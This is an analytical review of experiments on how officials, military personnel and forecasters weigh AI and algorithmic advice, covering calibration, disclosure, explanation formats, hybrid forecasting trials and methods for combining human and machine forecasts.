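According to research summarised in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), people can rely less on language models that convey uncertainty. Lower reliance is not always an improvement. In the LSAT experiment, showing the model's probabilities reduced agreement with its right answers from 62.5% to 55.0% and raised recovery from its wrong answers from 27.5% to 35.0%. Overall accuracy barely changed, going from 48.5% to 47.0%.

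A forecast of 7% expresses uncertainty about the event, but it does not show how firm the estimate is. A supplier could run the system repeatedly and publish the range of results. A figure that varies between 6% and 8% deserves different treatment from one that varies between 2% and 25%, although a narrow range would not rule out a mistake common to every run.

Evidence on disclosing AI authorship is mixed. Marusich and colleagues cite studies in which disclosure reduced trust, while Hackenburg and colleagues cite a finding that AI labels did not make messages less persuasive. Both could be true, since people can report less trust in a text and still be persuaded by it.

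*Man vs. Machine* (Keenan, Koo and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of disclosing AI use on 366 readers in eleven African and Asian countries, about a third of whom reported having high influence on policy. Each read a summary of food-policy research written by either researchers or ChatGPT. Regardless of who had actually written it, the experimenters told some readers that researchers had written the summary and others that researchers had used AI to generate it.

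When readers believed humans had written the summary, an estimated 70% rated the human version as high quality, compared with 54% for the AI version. When they believed AI had generated it, the figures were 60% for the human version and 65% for the AI version. Keenan and colleagues concluded that readers rate a summary lower when its authorship is ambiguous, and that disclosure removes this penalty.

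The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The offsetting effect of disclosure was significant at the 5% level on only one of five measures of quality. Every reader also received a statement about authorship, true or false, so no group was left to guess who wrote the summary. The AI statement added that the researchers had reviewed the text and took full responsibility for it, which may have reassured readers. Neither the true author nor the stated one significantly affected whether readers intended to use the summary. An office that labels its machine-written rationales therefore has no clear reason to expect readers to ignore them, especially if a named analyst has checked the text.

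### Formats that helped readers reject wrong advice

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides remedies for overreliance into those that make people consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is. Sources can do both. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding sources to a bare answer reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and increased agreement with right ones by 6, although participants clicked on a source in only about 28% of cases.

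The sources in that experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but officials cannot assume that a language model's sources will be. When the answer was wrong, adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with it from 68.2% to 76.9%, which undid most of the benefit of showing sources. A forecasting system could therefore show the probability and a few important sources first, and the full narrative only on request.

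Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers in the same experiment contradicted themselves. One put the share of South Americans living in Brazil at more than two thirds, then gave population figures that made it about half. People followed these answers less often than wrong answers with consistent explanations. A supplier should therefore flag contradictions rather than edit them out and leave the forecast uncorrected, which would remove a useful warning sign.

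Palod and colleagues tested whether arguments on both sides would help. Half of the answers their participants judged were wrong.

| Text shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
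| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

They concluded that only the two-sided format improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures do not support this, because the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers grew with every kind of text and was as large for the full trace as for the two-sided format. The two-sided format did produce the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, which matters most when acting on bad advice does serious harm. But each group had only 25 people, so the 7-point reduction could easily be due to chance.

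Bansal and colleagues had tried a similar idea, explaining the alternative answer only when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve, since doubting an answer did not always help them find the right one. Similarly, an official who doubts a forecast of 40% still needs her own figure. She is more likely to have one if she enters her estimate before seeing the system's forecast, then sees the strongest arguments that the border will close and that it will stay open side by side.

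## Experiments with civil servants, soldiers and security officials

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or online volunteers, who may not treat advice as officials do. Logg and colleagues, whose lay participants preferred advice from an algorithm, also tested national security professionals who forecast regularly. These professionals relied less on the algorithm's advice than the lay participants did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

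This is algorithm aversion, but it does not show that they distrusted machines in particular. People who are very sure of their own forecasts will give little weight to any adviser, so it matters how confident security officials are and whether that confidence is justified.

### Overconfidence among security officials

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They were taking courses that officers normally have to complete around the rank of colonel, at four military colleges including the NATO Defense College and the US National War College. About a quarter were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies.

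Each official read 30 to 40 statements and gave the probability that each was true. Most were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were about the future, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

The officials were badly calibrated. Statements they thought 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and statements they thought 10% likely were true 32% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them scored worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% to everything. The statements they considered more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge. Friedman calculated that 96% of them would have scored better by being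 less certain about every answer.

Such people will tend to underrate their advisers. An official who gives each of a series of statements a 90% probability, and believes her own figures, expects an average Brier score of 0.09. If only 57% of the statements are true, she scores 0.354. She will think an adviser who averages 0.15 on the same statements is less accurate than she is, although the adviser is far more accurate.

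Overestimating her own accuracy can lead an official to give too little weight to advice from both machines and colleagues. Suppose her typical error is 20 percentage points, a machine's is 10 and a colleague's is 20, and all the errors are independent. If she combines her estimate with one other, the formula for combining forecasts gives a best weight of 0.8 for the machine's estimate or 0.5 for the colleague's. If she wrongly believes that her own typical error is only 10 points, the formula gives 0.5 for the machine's and 0.2 for the colleague's. Researchers who offered her only the machine's advice could easily mistake her overconfidence for a dislike of algorithms.

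Friedman did not test how officials use advice, so it is an inference that overconfidence leads them to give advice little weight. This may not always hold. In the age-guessing experiment by Kovach and colleagues, people who claimed to be nearly certain adjusted more than they should have when an AI assistant contradicted them.

The survey also measured intuitions that officials formed quickly and with little at stake. More considered intelligence work can be underconfident, as Friedman notes by citing a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts. It would therefore be wrong to read every official assessment of 90% as 57%. However, the surveyed officials were even more overconfident in their 2,546 answers about future events than in their answers about current facts, although the questions about the future may have been harder.

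### Training and the wording of questions

Friedman randomly selected some officials to spend about two minutes reading a text before the survey. It showed how overconfident earlier participants had been and explained that almost all of them would have done better by being less certain. The 689 officials who read it had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 who did not, and nearly all of the improvement came from less extreme answers.

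This is a large improvement for a two-minute exercise, but the trained officials still did worse on average than someone who always answered 50%. Each official took only one survey, so the experiment could not measure how long the benefit lasts. An office could try the exercise before introducing a forecasting system, because officials who have just seen evidence of their overconfidence might give the system's forecasts more weight.

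Friedman advises officials to treat what seems likely as closer to 60% than 90%, and what seems unlikely as closer to 40% than 10%, and to correct other people's advice in the same way. This makes sense for advice from colleagues who are just as overconfident, but the right correction depends on each source's record. Correcting a well-calibrated forecasting system this way would be a mistake, because an official who read its 10% forecasts as nearly 40% would act on many warnings that she should ignore.

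Officials also tended to overestimate the probability of whichever statement they were given. For 280 questions, Friedman gave some officials one version and others its opposite. For instance, some estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average probabilities for the two versions should add up to no more than 100%, but they came to 110%.

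The wording of a question could distort a comparison between an official's estimate and a machine's forecast. Suppose an official gives a 50% chance when asked whether a border will close, but a 60% chance when asked whether it will stay open. If the machine puts the chance of closure at 40%, she differs from it by 10 points under the first wording and agrees with it under the second. An office that records officials' estimates before showing them a machine's forecast should therefore ask about both outcomes.

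The officials who used the American intelligence agencies' verbal scale instead of numbers were also overconfident, so the use of numbers was not the cause. Statements they called "almost certain" were true only 68% of the time.

### Dutch school boards and the childcare benefits scandal

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested directly whether officials treat an algorithm differently from a human expert. Participants acted as board members of a Dutch secondary school who had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the scores and others that consultants had. They told everyone that the scores were 95% accurate.

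The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which source to act on. The researchers counted participants as following the score if they dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher.

The first two studies used members of the public, who can sit on Dutch school boards, and the third used civil servants from national and local government. The second and third also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it agrees with what one already believes. The lowest-scoring teacher had a typical Dutch surname for some participants and was called El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, for others. Participants who held a negative stereotype of this group might accept a low score for El Amrani more easily.

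| Study | Participants | Followed the algorithm | Followed the consultants | Followed the score, Dutch name | Followed the score, Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% | – | – |
| 2 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

The last two columns cover only participants of Dutch descent and combine both kinds of advice.

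Citizens followed the algorithm and the consultants about equally often. Civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the consultants (p = 0.006). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc concluded that none of the studies showed automation bias.

The results show that calling the adviser an algorithm did not make participants more likely to follow its advice. But automation bias, as defined earlier, means following wrong advice, and this task had no right answer. If participants believed that the scores were 95% accurate, they arguably should have followed them more often, whoever had produced them. Instead, most dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation. Similarly, an official may give more weight to an ambassador's detailed cable explaining why a border will stay open than to a system's forecast of a 40% chance that it will close.

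The evidence for selective adherence among citizens is weak. The difference between 8.6% and 12.3% was significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction (p = 0.042, or 0.083 on a two-sided test). Most of the difference came from the participants who had consultants' scores, of whom 6.2% followed the score against a teacher with a Dutch name and 12.9% against one with a Moroccan name. Among those who had the algorithm's scores, the figures were 10.6% and 11.6%. The difference between the two groups' effects could be due to chance, so the study can't establish that people used the algorithm less selectively than the consultants' scores, but it also isn't good evidence that they used the algorithm selectively at all.

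The difference was reversed among civil servants, who were less likely to follow a low score when the teacher had the Moroccan name (p = 0.02).

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute the civil servants' behaviour mainly to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities had used a learning algorithm to select benefit applications for closer scrutiny, with nationality as one of its criteria, and employees then checked the selected applications by hand. The Dutch data protection authority ruled that both the automated selection and the officials' individual investigations were discriminatory. The authorities wrongly accused many families of fraud, most of them with dual nationality, and demanded repayments that could reach tens of thousands of euros.

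A parliamentary report on the scandal appeared in December 2020, and the government resigned in mid-January 2021. The civil servants took the survey in February. A third of them named the scandal when the researchers asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms. Among them, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, a difference that could easily be chance. If random assignment divided this group about evenly, the figures for everyone else were roughly 4% and 8.5%. A loss of trust in algorithms after the scandal would explain the wider gap among those who knew. But so few people followed the score in any group that the contrast between those who knew and those who did not could also be chance.

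Other explanations are possible. The civil servants were older than the citizens, and more of them had higher education. They belonged to a survey panel linked to the government, so they may have been especially careful not to appear prejudiced. No civil servants took the survey before the scandal, so their answers cannot be compared with earlier ones. The scandal is a plausible explanation, particularly for the reversed effect of the teacher's name, but the study does not prove it.

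If it is correct, officials can lose trust in a system because a different system failed. In the experiments on visible errors, by contrast, people reacted to mistakes made by the adviser they were judging. The teacher-scoring tool had no connection to the tax authorities and was described as 95% accurate. A scandal over a welfare algorithm gives officials some reason to doubt how carefully their government checks its software, but it is weak evidence about the accuracy of a forecasting system that has its own scored record.

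### Police officers and advice they already agreed with

In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) studied whether police officers are more likely to follow AI advice that matches their professional judgement, rather than their stereotypes. They gave 124 Dutch officers up to three scenarios in which suspects had fled after a burglary, a cash-machine robbery or a stabbing. The officers had to choose between two places to wait for the suspects, and a mock AI system recommended one.

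The researchers had interviewed police officers beforehand to find out which place most of them would choose. In the cash-machine scenario, for example, officers expected robbers to escape by motorway. The system randomly recommended either the place that fitted this judgement or the other one, with or without a short explanation. The officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7.

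| Recommended place | Trust without an explanation | Trust with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The one officers would expect | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| The other one | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Trust was 0.38 points higher on average when the recommendation fitted professional judgement (p = 0.003). Selten and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already thinks.

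However, an unbiased officer should show the same pattern. Suppose her own choice between two places is right 80% of the time and the system's is right 70% of the time, with independent errors. The system's recommendation then has a 90% chance of being right when it matches her choice, but only a 37% chance when it doesn't. She therefore has good reason to trust the system more when it agrees with her, if her judgement is as good as she thinks. The experiment could not test whether officers' judgement was that good, because the scenarios had no correct answer. A stereotype about a teacher's surname is different because it gives a school board no information about her work.

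Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it, but the relationship was weak. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of going to the recommended place, so an extra 0.38 points would raise the probability of following the system from 50% to only about 52%. Officers may also have gone to the recommended place because they would have gone there anyway, whether or not they trusted the recommendation. The researchers did not ask officers for their own choice before showing them the recommendation, so they could not separate following the system from agreeing with it.

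Explanations had no significant effect on trust. Selten and colleagues concluded that prior judgement matters far more than explanations, but their estimate of the effect of explanations was imprecise. The 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.13 points to a rise of 0.40, so explanations could have as large an effect as agreement with prior judgement.

### Cadets identifying aircraft

The tasks in the studies of teachers and fleeing suspects had no right answers, so researchers could not count how often officials followed bad advice or rejected good advice. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn designed a task with right answers for an experiment published in 2024. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries decided whether aircraft belonged to their own military or to an enemy, with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. They found that overreliance on AI varied with people's knowledge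 of it in a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most prone to overconfidence.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compared them with the 702 participants in the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

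Participants learned to recognise the aircraft by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had to identify ten aircraft under time pressure. In most rounds, they gave a first answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from AI or a human, whether it was right, and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

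The main results come from the easier rounds, where participants could see all the features they needed, and cover only advice from the AI.

| | Cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer that the AI recommended | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |

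Kahn and colleagues call the second row automation bias and the third row algorithm aversion. They conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias and about equally prone to algorithm aversion.

### What the percentages are percentages of

The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. The AI was wrong in about half of the rounds. When Kahn and colleagues analysed only those rounds and adjusted for other differences, they estimated that the AI misled cadets in 8.3% of their answers and the public in 18.2%. Both rates are about twice the headline figures, though the cadets were still misled less than half as often as the public.

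A bigger problem with the 45% figure is that much of what the study counts as algorithm aversion is simply agreement with the AI. If the AI was right in about half of the rounds, it gave right advice in about 258 of the cadets' rounds and 796 of the public's, and participants did not switch in about 90% of those rounds. That 90% must include people who had no reason to switch because their first answer was already right. Otherwise, about nine in ten first answers would have to be wrong in a task where guessing gets half of them right.

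This also undermines Kahn and colleagues' report that aversion was significantly more common than automation bias in both groups, because people who agreed with correct advice inflated the figure for aversion.

A calculation suggests how different the cadets' true rate of rejection could be. If their first answers were right 77% of the time, as in practice, right advice would have contradicted them in only about 59 rounds, and they would have switched in about 29 of these, or half. Wrong advice would have contradicted them in about 199 rounds, and they would have switched in 20, or 10%. If so, the cadets were quite good at telling right advice from wrong. The estimate is rough, because the test rounds were harder than practice and the AI may not have been right in exactly half of them. The same calculation implies that the public followed wrong advice more readily than right advice. That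 would be odd, so their first answers were probably better than their practice score suggests. Nobody can tell which group rejected good advice more often without knowing how accurate the first answers were.

Even a correct count of how often people rejected advice would not explain why they rejected it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. Cadets who scored 77% in practice had more reason to trust their first answers than members of the public who scored 52%.

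### Why the cadets followed less bad advice

The practice scores suggest a simple explanation for the cadets' advantage. The public scored 52%, hardly better than guessing. Someone who can barely tell the aircraft apart has little to lose by following an adviser, especially after reading that it has been extensively tested. She may also be unable to see that the advice is wrong, in which case following it would not be automation bias as defined earlier.

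After Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, knowledge of AI, trust in AI, age and sex, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 60% lower than the public's. But five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, since each answer changes the score by 20 points, so the adjustment probably does not remove all of the difference in skill between the two groups.

The two groups also took the test at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, by which time many more people had used chatbots and seen them make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because the aircraft task has not changed and the average person still knows little about AI. The first point is fair, but people's expectations of AI could have changed even if their technical knowledge did not. The groups also differed in nationality, since the cadets attended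 one American academy and the public came from nine countries.

The researchers suggest that West Point's training in AI and decision-making may explain the result, but accept that they cannot prove it. The cadets did know more about AI: 33 of the 236 answered both knowledge questions correctly, compared with 25 of the 9,000 people in the original experiment. Yet within the combined sample, people who knew more about AI were no less likely to follow its wrong advice. The researchers tested for a steady rise or fall with knowledge, so they could have missed a Dunning–Kruger pattern, but this finding does not directly support the idea that teaching people about AI protects them from following its wrong advice.

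A better test would randomly assign some cadets to take the training before the experiment and others after it. The two groups would then be the same age, at the same institution and in the same year.

### Responding to claims about testing

Whether the adviser was an AI system or a human made little difference to either group. Cadets changed their answer in 6.5% of cases after AI advice and 6.1% after human advice, and the public did so in 12.1% and 11.1%. Neither difference was significant. These figures seem too low, because the study's descriptive statistics give overall rates about twice as high, so the comparisons are more reliable than the rates themselves.

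Cadets changed their answer almost twice as often when the researchers said that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while members of the public changed theirs about equally often either way (11.7% against 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that the cadets' trust was well calibrated.

The cadets responded sensibly to what they had been told, but the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. The cadets were relying on an unsupported claim, much as an official would be if she trusted a supplier's statement that its forecasting system had performed well in tests. To decide how far to rely on the system, she would need the test results, preferably on questions like her own and from someone other than the supplier.

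### Senior officers and probabilities

Cadets are years away from making important decisions, but Paul Lushenko's *AI, Trust, and the War Room* (2025) describes a conjoint experiment with senior American officers. In a conjoint experiment, people judge hypothetical options whose features vary at random, which lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects their judgments. According to Kahn and colleagues, this work and an earlier study of cadets show that military respondents trust AI in theory but are conservative about how the armed forces should use and oversee it. This type of study can show which features make officers say they would trust a system, but it does not measure how far a forecast from that system would change their own estimate.

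None of these experiments tested senior decision-makers who were given the probability of a future event. The security professionals studied by Logg and colleagues come closest, but they make forecasts, whereas ministers and generals mostly receive them. Friedman asked fairly senior officials for probabilities but gave them no advice. The Dutch and West Point experiments gave advice but asked people to choose among two or three options.

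That difference affects what counts as rejecting advice. In the border example, the official should move from 10% to 34% when the more accurate system forecasts 40%. But if an experiment only let her answer "it will close" or "it will stay open", she would rightly answer "stay open" both before and after seeing the forecast. The researchers would record no effect from the advice, although she had used it correctly. Experiments with fixed options can therefore make people look less responsive to advice than they are.

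Seniority could make officials better or worse at judging when to overrule a machine. A minister may have private information that justifies doing so, or may have risen through an organisation that rewards people for sounding certain. Pressure may also affect officials' judgement. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. An online survey about teachers or aircraft shapes can't reproduce that stress.

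Researchers could run part of the missing experiment without much difficulty. In most of the classes that Friedman approached, more than 90% of officials took part in return for feedback on their biases. Researchers could ask similar classes for probabilities of future events, show each official a forecast randomly attributed to a machine or a human analyst, and let the official revise their estimates. They could then compute the weight of advice and, once the outcomes were known, compare it with the weight that would have produced the most accurate forecasts.

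## Trials in which forecasters saw machine forecasts

One trial comes close to that missing experiment, although its participants were not officials. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition to test whether people and statistical models together could forecast world events better than people alone. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes SAGE, a system that one of the competing teams built, and its results from April to November 2019.

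### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

The trial had 1,085 users and 398 questions on subjects ranging from battle deaths and flu cases to exchange rates and the resignation of national leaders. The organisers recruited the users through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for paid online tasks. SAGE's users earned $20 for each weekly session of at least five forecasts and could win prizes for accuracy.

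The machine forecasts shown to forecasters came mainly from ARIMA, a standard method that predicts future values in a series from its past values. The rules barred the team from tuning models by hand, and new data sources sometimes arrived only hours before the questions did. ARIMA forecasts were available for 177 of the questions.

The team randomly assigned SAGE's 547 users to three groups. The first saw news articles and charts of past data, and the second also saw the ARIMA forecast on the chart. The third could switch between models, change the range of data and adjust the model's forecast. The control group, the other 538 people, used a different platform without charts or models.

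SAGE then combined its users' forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones and to people with good records. It added the machine's forecast, which counted as much as eight average forecasters on questions with a data series and four on other questions. The best official SAGE method had a Brier score of 0.3065, about 10% better than the 0.3398 of the best control method. (This version of the score runs from 0 to 2, so its values on yes-or-no questions are twice the usual ones.)

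The machine forecasts account for at most part of the 10% gain. SAGE's best method also used the control group's forecasts, so it drew on about twice as many people. Benjamin and colleagues calculated that SAGE's way of combining human forecasts, applied to the control group alone, would have produced 31% of the gain. Adding the forecasts of SAGE's own users raised this to 97%, and including the machine forecasts directly in the combination supplied the last 3%. The 66% that came from adding SAGE's users may be partly due to the models, which about two thirds of those users could see, and partly due to the larger number of people.

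On the subset of questions that the researchers' strongest model covered, the combined forecasts of people who could see model forecasts scored 6% better than those of people who couldn't. Adding the model's forecasts to the pool improved scores by another 2–3%. Neither effect was statistically significant by itself.

Machine forecasts made more difference when there were fewer human forecasters. The researchers deleted forecasters at random to simulate a crowd spread over more questions, and found that including the model in the combined forecast prevented much of the loss in accuracy. A small government unit that watches many countries also has few forecasters for each question.

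### Which forecasters gained

The table shows individual scores adjusted for the difficulty of each question. Lower scores are better, and the last column gives the cutoff score for the best quarter.

| Group | Mean | Median | Best quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 |
| Past data | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 |
| Past data and model forecast | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 |
| Adjustable models | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 |

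Benjamin and colleagues concluded that machine forecasts help skilled forecasters but not average ones. The control group had the best mean and median, but the people who saw a model forecast did best in the last column. Their lead over the control group in that column was larger where charts were available (−0.618 against −0.545).

But these figures may describe individual forecasts that were good, rather than people who forecast well overall. The scores have a standard deviation of about 1 in every group, which is much larger than it would be if each person's scores had first been averaged over dozens of questions. Scores also varied most in the group that saw the single model forecast, as one would expect if the model made people bolder, so that they did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong.

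The team had added the adjustable models because Dietvorst and colleagues found in experiments that people were more willing to use a model if they could change its forecasts. SAGE's users rarely adjusted the models, and being able to do so did not clearly improve accuracy. One difference is that the laboratory participants had to commit to the model or reject it, whereas SAGE's users could look at the model's forecast and then enter any number they liked.

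Training seems to have helped more. Some users took a half-hour course on how the models worked and how to avoid trusting them too much or too little. They then forecast better than users who had read popular articles about forecasting (*d* = 0.56). The course also taught probability, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from handling machine advice better.

### Language-model assistants

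In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) tested assistants that people could question, unlike SAGE's models, which only gave numbers. In November 2023, the study's 991 online participants forecast six quantities for the following month, including migrant arrivals across the Mediterranean, commercial flights in operation and the rouble's exchange rate.

Two groups had assistants built on GPT-4-Turbo, which OpenAI had released that month. The researchers told one assistant to follow the practices of superforecasters, such as starting from past cases and giving a range, and the other to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model told not to forecast, so the trial did not compare assisted people with people working alone.

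When the researchers asked each assistant directly for forecasts, the superforecasting assistant was closer to the truth on all six questions. For example, it overestimated migrant arrivals by 20%, while the overconfident assistant overestimated them by 471%. Yet both groups of users had smaller errors than the control group, by 24% with the superforecasting assistant and 28% with the overconfident one. The difference between the two groups was not significant.

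One question, about Bitcoin's hash rate (a measure of the computing power on its network), had a large influence on this result. Many people seem to have given the price of a bitcoin instead, but users of the overconfident assistant made this mistake less often. The table shows forecast errors with and without that question, in units that are comparable across questions. Schoenegger and colleagues had not planned to exclude the question, so the second and fourth rows are exploratory.

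| Error | Control | Superforecasting assistant | Overconfident assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, all questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Average, without Bitcoin | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Median, all questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Median, without Bitcoin | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

The trial can't show whether the result in the first row arose because users recognized the bad advice and kept only what was useful. Nobody gave an estimate before consulting the assistant, so weight of advice can't be calculated. Bad advice can also improve a worse guess. Someone who thinks 10,000 flights will operate on a day when the true number is 100,000 would get closer by copying an assistant that is 46% too high.

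The last row suggests that this is roughly what happened. Without the Bitcoin question, the overconfident assistant reduced the average error but nearly doubled the median. Schoenegger and colleagues present the medians as the accuracy of each group's combined forecast, but their description could also mean the typical person's error. On either reading, the assistant prevented wild guesses but made the middle of the group less accurate, which is hard to explain if users could recognise bad advice.

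Forecasters who consult the same AI assistant may all adopt the same error, which is a further problem for anyone averaging their forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI assistance as a new kind of social influence, because many forecasters can privately consult a single source. If five ministries each ask the same model about a border closure, their forecasts may be mistaken for five independent opinions.

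The two trials had different results on whether the effect of machine help depends on a forecaster's skill. Schoenegger and colleagues found that the assistants were about equally helpful to more and less skilled forecasters, but they measured skill with only three short questions.

### How far the machines have moved

Both trials used forecasting systems that are now badly out of date. SAGE's models could not read news articles. The GPT-4-Turbo assistants had no internet access, and their training data ended in April 2023, seven months before the trial. Schoenegger and colleagues note that the original GPT-4 had not done significantly better than random guessing in a forecasting tournament earlier that year.

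*AIA Forecaster* (November 2025) describes a system that, like Cassi AI's, searches for evidence and has one model reconcile several forecasts. The system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. It was less accurate than busy prediction markets, but combining its forecasts with the market price was more accurate than using the price alone. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the median member of the public once ranked second on ForecastBench, behind the superforecasters, but had fallen to 22nd by October 2025.

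Ordinary people would probably gain more from a current system than from the 2023 assistants. The older trials give much less guidance on whether people can improve a current system's forecasts.

### Showing the number or averaging it in

An office can show people the machine's forecast and let them revise their own, or it can collect the two separately and average them. *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (2024) compared these methods, with the machines instead of the people revising their forecasts. GPT-4 and Claude 2 became 17–28% more accurate after seeing the median human forecast, but a simple average of the human and machine forecasts was even more accurate.

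Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, studied the same choice on 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. Their best language model was clearly worse than these forecasts, with a Brier score 25% higher. But combining the existing forecasts with those of four language models improved the score by 3.35% (95% confidence interval 1.80% to 4.90%).

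A weaker forecaster can help if its disagreements tend to point away from the stronger one's errors. Write *g* for the existing forecast, *f* for the machine's and *y* for the outcome (1 or 0). The best weight on the machine is then

*w* = −average of (*f* − *g*)(*g* − *y*) ÷ average of (*f* − *g*)²

and the Brier score falls by the square of the first average divided by the second. This is the earlier formula for combining forecasts in a form that an office can apply to its own records. Suppose the machine typically differs from the office by 20 points, so that the squared difference averages 0.04, and the first average is −0.01. The machine should get a weight of 0.25, and the Brier score will fall by 0.0025, about as much as in the study.

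When a language model's prompt included the existing forecast, the possible gain from combining the two forecasts fell by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. The model's answer had presumably moved towards the existing forecast and lost some of its independence. An analyst who pastes the embassy's estimate into a forecasting system's prompt risks the same loss.

The language models made larger corrections in thinly traded markets and small crowds than in busy ones. This is encouraging for governments, whose questions seldom have a busy market, but Tiwari and colleagues used freely downloadable models without internet search and asked them about events whose outcomes were already known. They required each model's training data to end at least 31 days before the forecast date, which reduces but can't eliminate the risk that the data contained the answer.

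### The hybrid confirmation tree

Averaging leaves nobody in particular responsible for the final figure. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, propose a procedure in which a human always approves the decision:

1. A person and a machine each answer yes or no without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, that answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person decides.

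The two people can overrule the machine only when both disagree with it. Suppose each person is right 70% of the time, the machine is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. Two people who agree are right 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09), or 84%, of the time, so they should overrule the machine. The tree calls in the second person in 38% of cases and is right 82.6% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a majority vote of three people. But if the machine is right 90% of the time, the tree is right only 86.8% of the time, so the people make the forecasts less accurate than the machine's alone.

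Berger and colleagues tested the tree by recombining answers that people and machines had already given. Two of their six datasets concern geopolitical forecasts.

| | Hybrid Forecasting Competition | ForecastBench |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 52 | 422 |
| People | 111 | 500 |
| Machine | Statistical time-series model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Gain over a three-person majority | 10.4 points | 4.5 points |

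In the first dataset, the tree also needed 28% fewer human answers than the majority vote. The tree beat majority votes of up to 15 people in all six datasets, partly because people tended to make the same mistakes as each other. But it was less accurate than the machine alone in every dataset. The reasons for using it on such questions are therefore accountability, or doubt about whether the machine will stay as accurate as it has been.

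The tree also discards most of the information in a probability. If the cut-off is 50%, an official's forecast of 10% and a system's forecast of 40% both count as "no" to the border question, so nobody calls in a second official and the warning is lost. Berger and colleagues show that lowering the machine's cut-off catches more real events but also produces more false alarms. With a cut-off of 20%, the system's 40% would count as a "yes" and the question would go to a second official. She would need to know that she was judging whether the risk was high enough to matter, rather than whether the closure was more likely than not.

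### A pilot with newer models

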